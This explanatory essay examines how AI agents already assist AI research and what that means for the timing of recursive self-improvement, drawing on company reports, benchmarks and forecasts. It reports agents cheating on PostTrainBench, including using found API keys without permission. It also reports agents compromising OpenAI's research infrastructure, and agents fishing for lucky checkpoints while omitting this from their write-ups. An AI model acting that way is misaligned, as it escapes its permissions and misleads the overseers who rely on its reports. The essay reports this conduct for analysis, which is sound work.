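### What agents do at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about how agents help with research than about who makes their training tasks. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic notes that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the latest model as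 they would without AI. Anthropic suspects that this estimate is also somewhat too high.

Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a set of checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up.

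A more open-ended experiment asked how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, recovered 97%.

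The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for a solution once someone has defined success, but defining success is a large part of designing a task.

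Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, but it has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving on smaller decisions. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unproductive direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the results don't fairly compare people with models, but they do show improvement from one model to the next.

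OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in its research organization ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices. These figures don't measure how much useful work the agents completed.

Agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July, but the agents still needed a lot of help with longer jobs. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a model.

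OpenAI gives no figure for the share of training tasks that agents write. It sorts agents' work into six phases of research, and the "Build" phase covers both code and datasets, so its published figures don't show whether agents write many of its environments or few.

OpenAI's account also suggests why environments may become harder to automate. In July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that runs training containers and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Training resumed under much tighter restrictions. An environment for a very capable agent has to contain the agent as well as give it something to practise on, and a company may be reluctant to let another model design the containment.

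### Agents that run the training themselves

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can take over post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Post-training here involves much more than building tasks. Each agent gets a small base model, one graphics processor and ten hours. It has to choose the data and the training method without human help or starter code, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page. The final score is an average over four base models, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks.

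The table shows results from the March 2026 paper. The agents' scores come from Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, and the prompting score comes from the essay *To Train or To Game*.

| What produced the score | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent | 9.9% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt, no training | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as the agent | 21.5% |
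| Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent | 23.2% |
| The developers' own trained versions | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score, but putting examples in the prompt achieved most of that gain. The best agent closed only about 15% of the gap between the prompting score and the score of the developers' versions. The comparison with developers is also uneven, since their teams had far more than the agents' ten hours and one processor. Agents had been improving quickly, and GPT-5.2 more than doubled Sonnet 4.5's September 2025 score within months. Newer models have appeared since March.

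Agents did much better when they could train a model for one skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a version of Google's Gemma-3-4B that scored 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google's version also had to be good at many other things, which gave the specialist an advantage.

*PostTrainBench* describes agents that cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using API keys they had found to generate data without permission. An agent that designs training for another model can exploit the measure of success, just as a solver can exploit a grader. If people don't notice, the cheating could end up in the model that the agent trains.

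According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent to post-train GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model it has released, from a fairly vague prompt. Luna is the cheapest model in the same family, so a strong model was training a weaker one, not its own successor. OpenAI judged that neither model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

### Inventing a better training method

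Epoch AI tested whether agents could improve on training methods developed by people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and no internet access, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

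Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and after Owen and Bye corrected for this and for improvements that fell outside the rules, only 15% remained. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. After failing to make progress, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described the repeats in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye had to check every result, which reduces the labour that automation is supposed to save.

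This percentage is very different from the 97% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two were measured against different baselines. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week to work on a problem with plenty of room for improvement, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a published method, which researchers had presumably written up because it worked unusually well. Both are single cases, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how agents would do on a typical research problem.

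Newer models did better at Epoch AI's task, but they probably already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had trained on more recent data, and both showed signs of having memorized details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a different change as its main idea, although that change contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the original paper, but none of these attempts matched the published result, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

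## What this implies for the timing of recursive self-improvement

The case that task design could lead to rapid self-improvement is that a better model can build better tasks, those tasks train a still better model, and that model builds the next set. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of an AI safety organisation, called this a flywheel in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). If each round makes the next improvement larger or quicker, progress will accelerate even if people do no extra work.

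How much model-designed training tasks affect the timing of recursive self-improvement depends on how much of AI research consists of building tasks, and on whether the gains persist from one generation of models to the next.

### Two rough calculations

Suppose that building tasks takes a third of all research effort. That is only a forum commenter's guess, and it covered all work on data as well as environments. If models did this third instantly, the other two thirds would take as long as before:

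speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

Research that used to take three years would take two. If models only halved the time spent on tasks, the speed-up would be 1.2.

This calculation estimates a limit on how fast companies could do the same research, but not on how good the results could be. Models might build far more tasks than people could, or fit them more closely to the model being trained. The calculation also assumes the rest of the research doesn't speed up, although the same models write code and run experiments. If they also doubled the speed of the other two thirds, research would go three times as fast.

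The second calculation concerns the size of the gains. Suppose the first round of self-made tasks adds 4 points to a model's score, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain, 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, never exceeds 8 points. The table shows how strongly the total depends on the ratio between one gain and the next.

| Each gain as a multiple of the last | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
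|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 16.4 | 35.1 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | none |
| 1.1 | 24.4 | 229 | none |

Progress is steady if each round brings the same gain, and it compounds only if the gains grow. In the published closed loops, the gains mostly shrink, often by more than half. R-Zero's successive gains in maths with the 4-billion-parameter model were 5.5, 0.3 and 0.7 points, followed by a loss of 2.6.

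But a company's loop isn't closed, because between rounds it can add computing power, outside data and a new base model, any of which might start the series again. The calculation also leaves out how long each round takes. Even equal gains would produce accelerating progress if each round took less time than the last.

### Better tasks as part of the existing trend

In September 2025, Greenblatt argued that better training environments would keep AI progress on its existing trend and probably wouldn't push it above that trend. Some people expected a sudden jump because companies had been training on poor environments and would soon have good ones. But better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. AI's fairly steady progress has come from many hard-won advances, a lot of which looked like breakthroughs to the people working on them.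 By Greenblatt's count, perhaps two advances in about 20 years had clearly broken the trend: training neural networks at substantial scale, and possibly scaling up generative pretraining.

Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to environments that models build. Models will help people make mediocre environments well before they can make excellent ones alone, so there is no obvious point at which the feedback loop would suddenly start. Greenblatt accepted that the loop could eventually make progress faster than exponential, but expected the effect to build gradually.

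In the post, Greenblatt guessed that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environment. To do most of this work itself, a model would have to complete day-long jobs at least 80% of the time. Greenblatt expected that in about three years, or around 2028. DeepSeek's agent already designs coding tasks with little help, but it works within a format that people devised, so it doesn't yet meet this standard.

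Greenblatt also expected better data-generation methods to carry over to later models less well than other algorithmic advances. This weakens the flywheel, because some of the work must be repeated for each generation.

### Whether progress depends on human experts

In the earlier post, Greenblatt thought models would struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves. By the time of an August 2026 debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt thought they were "pretty good" at it, given some sense of what the environment should be.

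The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that this was enough. An industry worth tens of billions of dollars has turned expert judgement into tasks and worked examples, and Patel thinks this explains much of the improvement in coding. Making GPT-3.5 a better programmer in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts. A model would need similar tasks and examples to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress. As a sign of how much AI companies value expert work, Patel also cited a report that Google was paying almost $2 billion for Mechanize, the task-building company that Erdil and colleagues work for.

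Greenblatt replied that removing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't make a huge difference to how good models are at AI research. He said environments had improved since 2024 mainly because companies had learned which ones to build and now used a lot of AI labour to build them. Companies also spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data.

Patel compared expert data to oil, which is about 1.5% of GDP but without which the economy would stop. This is a good objection to judging importance by spending, and it also applies to the first calculation, because a job that takes a third or a twentieth of the effort may still be irreplaceable.

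A direct test would help more than spending figures. Greenblatt described one in which a strong model builds two training pipelines, one using the best current methods and very few human experts, and the other using 2024 methods and many experts. Greenblatt expected the first to do quite well.

Greenblatt forecast that AI would fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and that four or five years' worth of progress might then happen in one. Patel had been sceptical but came to think such a speed-up was plausible.

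### Forethought's three kinds of data bottleneck

The research organisation Forethought takes up Patel's concern in more detail. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three things that a developer might lack:

- **Quantity:** more data of a kind the developer already has, such as extra coding environments of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** data that teach the same skills to a higher standard, such as harder coding environments.
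- **Coverage:** data on skills that are missing altogether, such as the steps in building a financial model when the existing data show only finished ones.

The title's confident claim applies to the period after AI has matched people at AI research, and Forethought is less confident about the period before. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to carry over only partly to new work, and there is little data showing good research judgement. If that doesn't change, companies may have to build tasks for most parts of AI research, which Forethought says could delay automation significantly. Good automatic task design would therefore be most valuable in this earlier period.

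Forethought calls the next stage a software intelligence explosion, in which models rapidly improve AI software inside a data centre while the supply of computing grows slowly. Forethought expects quantity to matter little at this stage, because better software by definition gets the same ability from less data and computing. However, it expects two slowdowns.

The first is a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned current techniques from millions of human-written posts and programs. When a model invents a replacement, no such material exists, and the next model won't learn nearly as much from one write-up of the discovery. Models can generate the missing examples, but this takes computing power and time.

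The other slowdown comes when data become as good as the best human work. Until then, developers can improve their data by hiring experts or by asking models to rebuild existing software. After that, models have to create tasks that teach them to make better software than any that exists. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but expects further improvement to be harder.

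Neither slowdown would necessarily prevent acceleration if it lengthened every step by the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the whole intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

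These numbers are judgements, and the conclusion depends on the penalty staying roughly constant. If the penalty doubled at each step, so that the first step took 1.5 times as long, the second three times and the third six times, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. The stalled self-play runs show that a loop's problems can grow as it continues, though those loops were small and had none of the outside help a company could provide.

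### Two arguments for slower progress

Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help to improve themselves. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because the process loses efficiency as it grows.

Part of the loss occurs because the automated work is narrow. An agent can lower one test score, but a leading model has to improve in many ways at once without getting worse in others. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance. Tasks can directly measure progress in reinforcement learning, but a model that improves at them won't necessarily get better at designing experiments or building its successor.

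Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 worthwhile jobs a day. Lambert expects models to have the same difficulty, since copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Proposers that collapse into asking repetitive questions fit this prediction. Companies must also divide limited computing power between competing projects, and Lambert doubts they would hand experiments costing billions of dollars entirely to AI.

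In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that general superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that models confined to a data centre would keep raising their scores on tests they had made or been given, but much of the improvement would not carry over to the outside world.

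Reed argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that most practice material doesn't exist. Programmers leave behind their code, but negotiators and managers mostly leave descriptions of what they did. Training on descriptions is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem, because the relevant data don't exist.

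Reed also does not think that models could simulate what is missing. Whether customers will like a product depends on preferences that appear only when they choose. Even in coding, where automatic tests work unusually well, Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. A loop that trained only on those tests could not distinguish the solutions maintainers would reject from the ones they would accept.

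The argument is strongest for politics and business, and weaker for AI research. A company doing AI research already has the real setting where its models will work, and can see whether a new training method succeeds. Greenblatt adds that AI wouldn't need political skill to transform the world if it were good enough at designing chips, factories and robots.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI says it met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. This is a system that carries out well-defined research under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, so it would have to choose many of the goals that people still choose today.

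OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to be limited more and more by how far monitoring can be trusted. The March 2028 target could therefore slip even if the technical work succeeds.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

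*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the evaluation organisation METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

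This is quicker than the steady trend Greenblatt described in 2025, and quicker than Lambert's argument would suggest. It doesn't refute either, because progress may have shifted to a faster steady rate instead of continuing to accelerate. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of notes begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the leading edge of the field did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may have received the same benefit from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

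If that is right, reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, which makes the tasks used in training more important. But the acceleration is then weaker evidence for the flywheel, because people could have designed most of those tasks.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of Forethought, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Acceleration will continue only if more capable models supply more research labour, that labour produces more research even when computing is limited, and that research produces still more capable models. The METR report gave Davidson strong evidence for the first condition but only a little for the second.

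### Where the forecasts divide

Much of the disagreement is about whether training can produce good judgement about goals. Greenblatt thinks it can, because much of AI research is easy to score. A model can practise training small networks to a given loss, or finding a bug planted in a training program. Partial progress, such as achieving half of a desired speed-up, is easier to measure than in mathematics, where a researcher may not know how close a proof is. Companies can also wait to see which real experiments succeeded, and turn those into new tasks.

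Greenblatt says decisions about very large experiments are the hardest part to learn, since a company gets only a few attempts at them. Lambert thinks that intuition and the ability to manage complexity will remain scarce for longer. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions shows that models' judgement is improving, while Epoch AI's October experiment found that models still struggled to invent a strong training method. Both tests gave the model a goal, so they provide little evidence about whether it could choose what a successor ought to learn.

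Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, would deliberately leave part of that choice to people. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they argue that people and AI doing research together will make faster and safer progress than AI working alone. They list as open problems the quality, correctness and diversity of tasks that models make for themselves, and whether the benefits extend beyond synthetic tasks.

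That last problem is the second main source of disagreement. Patel points out that nobody can put running a successful business or negotiating a trade deal into a container and repeat it thousands of times. Greenblatt expects models that practise learning quickly in many different environments to learn such jobs while doing them. He also notes that every hard-to-check skill he can think of has improved a good deal since GPT-4.

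Forethought answers the same worry by distinguishing a trained network from a learning algorithm. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can train a network to play either game. Models might therefore develop an efficient way of learning from checkable tasks and then apply it to real work. If 1,000 people in each job recorded what they did for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience per job. Forethought guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. Reed doubts that a data centre contains problems varied enough to show which learning algorithm is best. Both accept that the model eventually needs real-world data, but they disagree about how much and how quickly people would supply it.

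Existing measurements give mixed support for transfer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on other metrics, but not on an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, even a fairly small change in the setting can hide part of the benefit of that training, though one test is weak evidence for a general rule.

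The forecasts also depend on how far compute limits the testing of ideas. A model can write a million tasks with little compute, but finding out which ones help a large successor requires training that successor. Greenblatt expects researchers to get around this by doing more work at small scale. The price of output from the best models has risen only from about $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 to about $50 for Anthropic's Mythos. Greenblatt takes this as a sign that companies have kept models smaller than they could have, partly to train more of them and learn faster.

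Small tests help only if their results hold at large scale. Forethought says some algorithmic advances appear only with more computing power, and losing those advances might halve the rate of progress once computing power stops growing quickly. It thinks this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion, making it a more serious obstacle than any of the data bottlenecks. Davidson sees Anthropic's doubled speed as evidence against the strictest views about computing limits, but still thinks the limits could take effect later.

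### Faster progress from pretraining

These arguments don't settle whether task design is the most important route to recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of rapid progress in a part of training that uses no reinforcement learning tasks.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in AI development harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which is their average loss per token, on OpenAI code they did not train on. This was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

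*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

Better reinforcement learning tasks can't have caused this directly, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The tasks may still have contributed indirectly, by training the agents that now help with pretraining research. In this longer version of the flywheel, good tasks produce good research agents, which then improve every stage of training.

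In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers a less dramatic explanation for the steep fall in loss. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, the fall is partly catching up and should slow down. Nine months of loss data after the break are too little to tell which explanation is right.

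A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into greater ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indexes show no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

Reinforcement learning is one way to teach a model to use that output well, and its effect can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore can't fully explain recent progress either.

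Even within pretraining, much of the progress comes from choosing better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of publicly known methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs and training methods. The effect may be smaller in large models, which have more capacity to absorb low-quality text.

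Most of these improvements came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. A research agent could measure whether a new filter helps by training a small model on the filtered data, without asking an expert to write anything. This kind of data work may therefore be easier to automate than designing tasks, which requires a working environment and a grader for each task.

On this evidence, automatic task design is unlikely to determine by itself when recursive self-improvement happens. It could make it happen sooner by training better research agents, especially if Forethought is right that companies need tasks covering most of AI research. Policy could also make task design more important. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that such limits would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement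 learning instead. If that happened, the supply of good tasks would have much more influence on how fast models improve.
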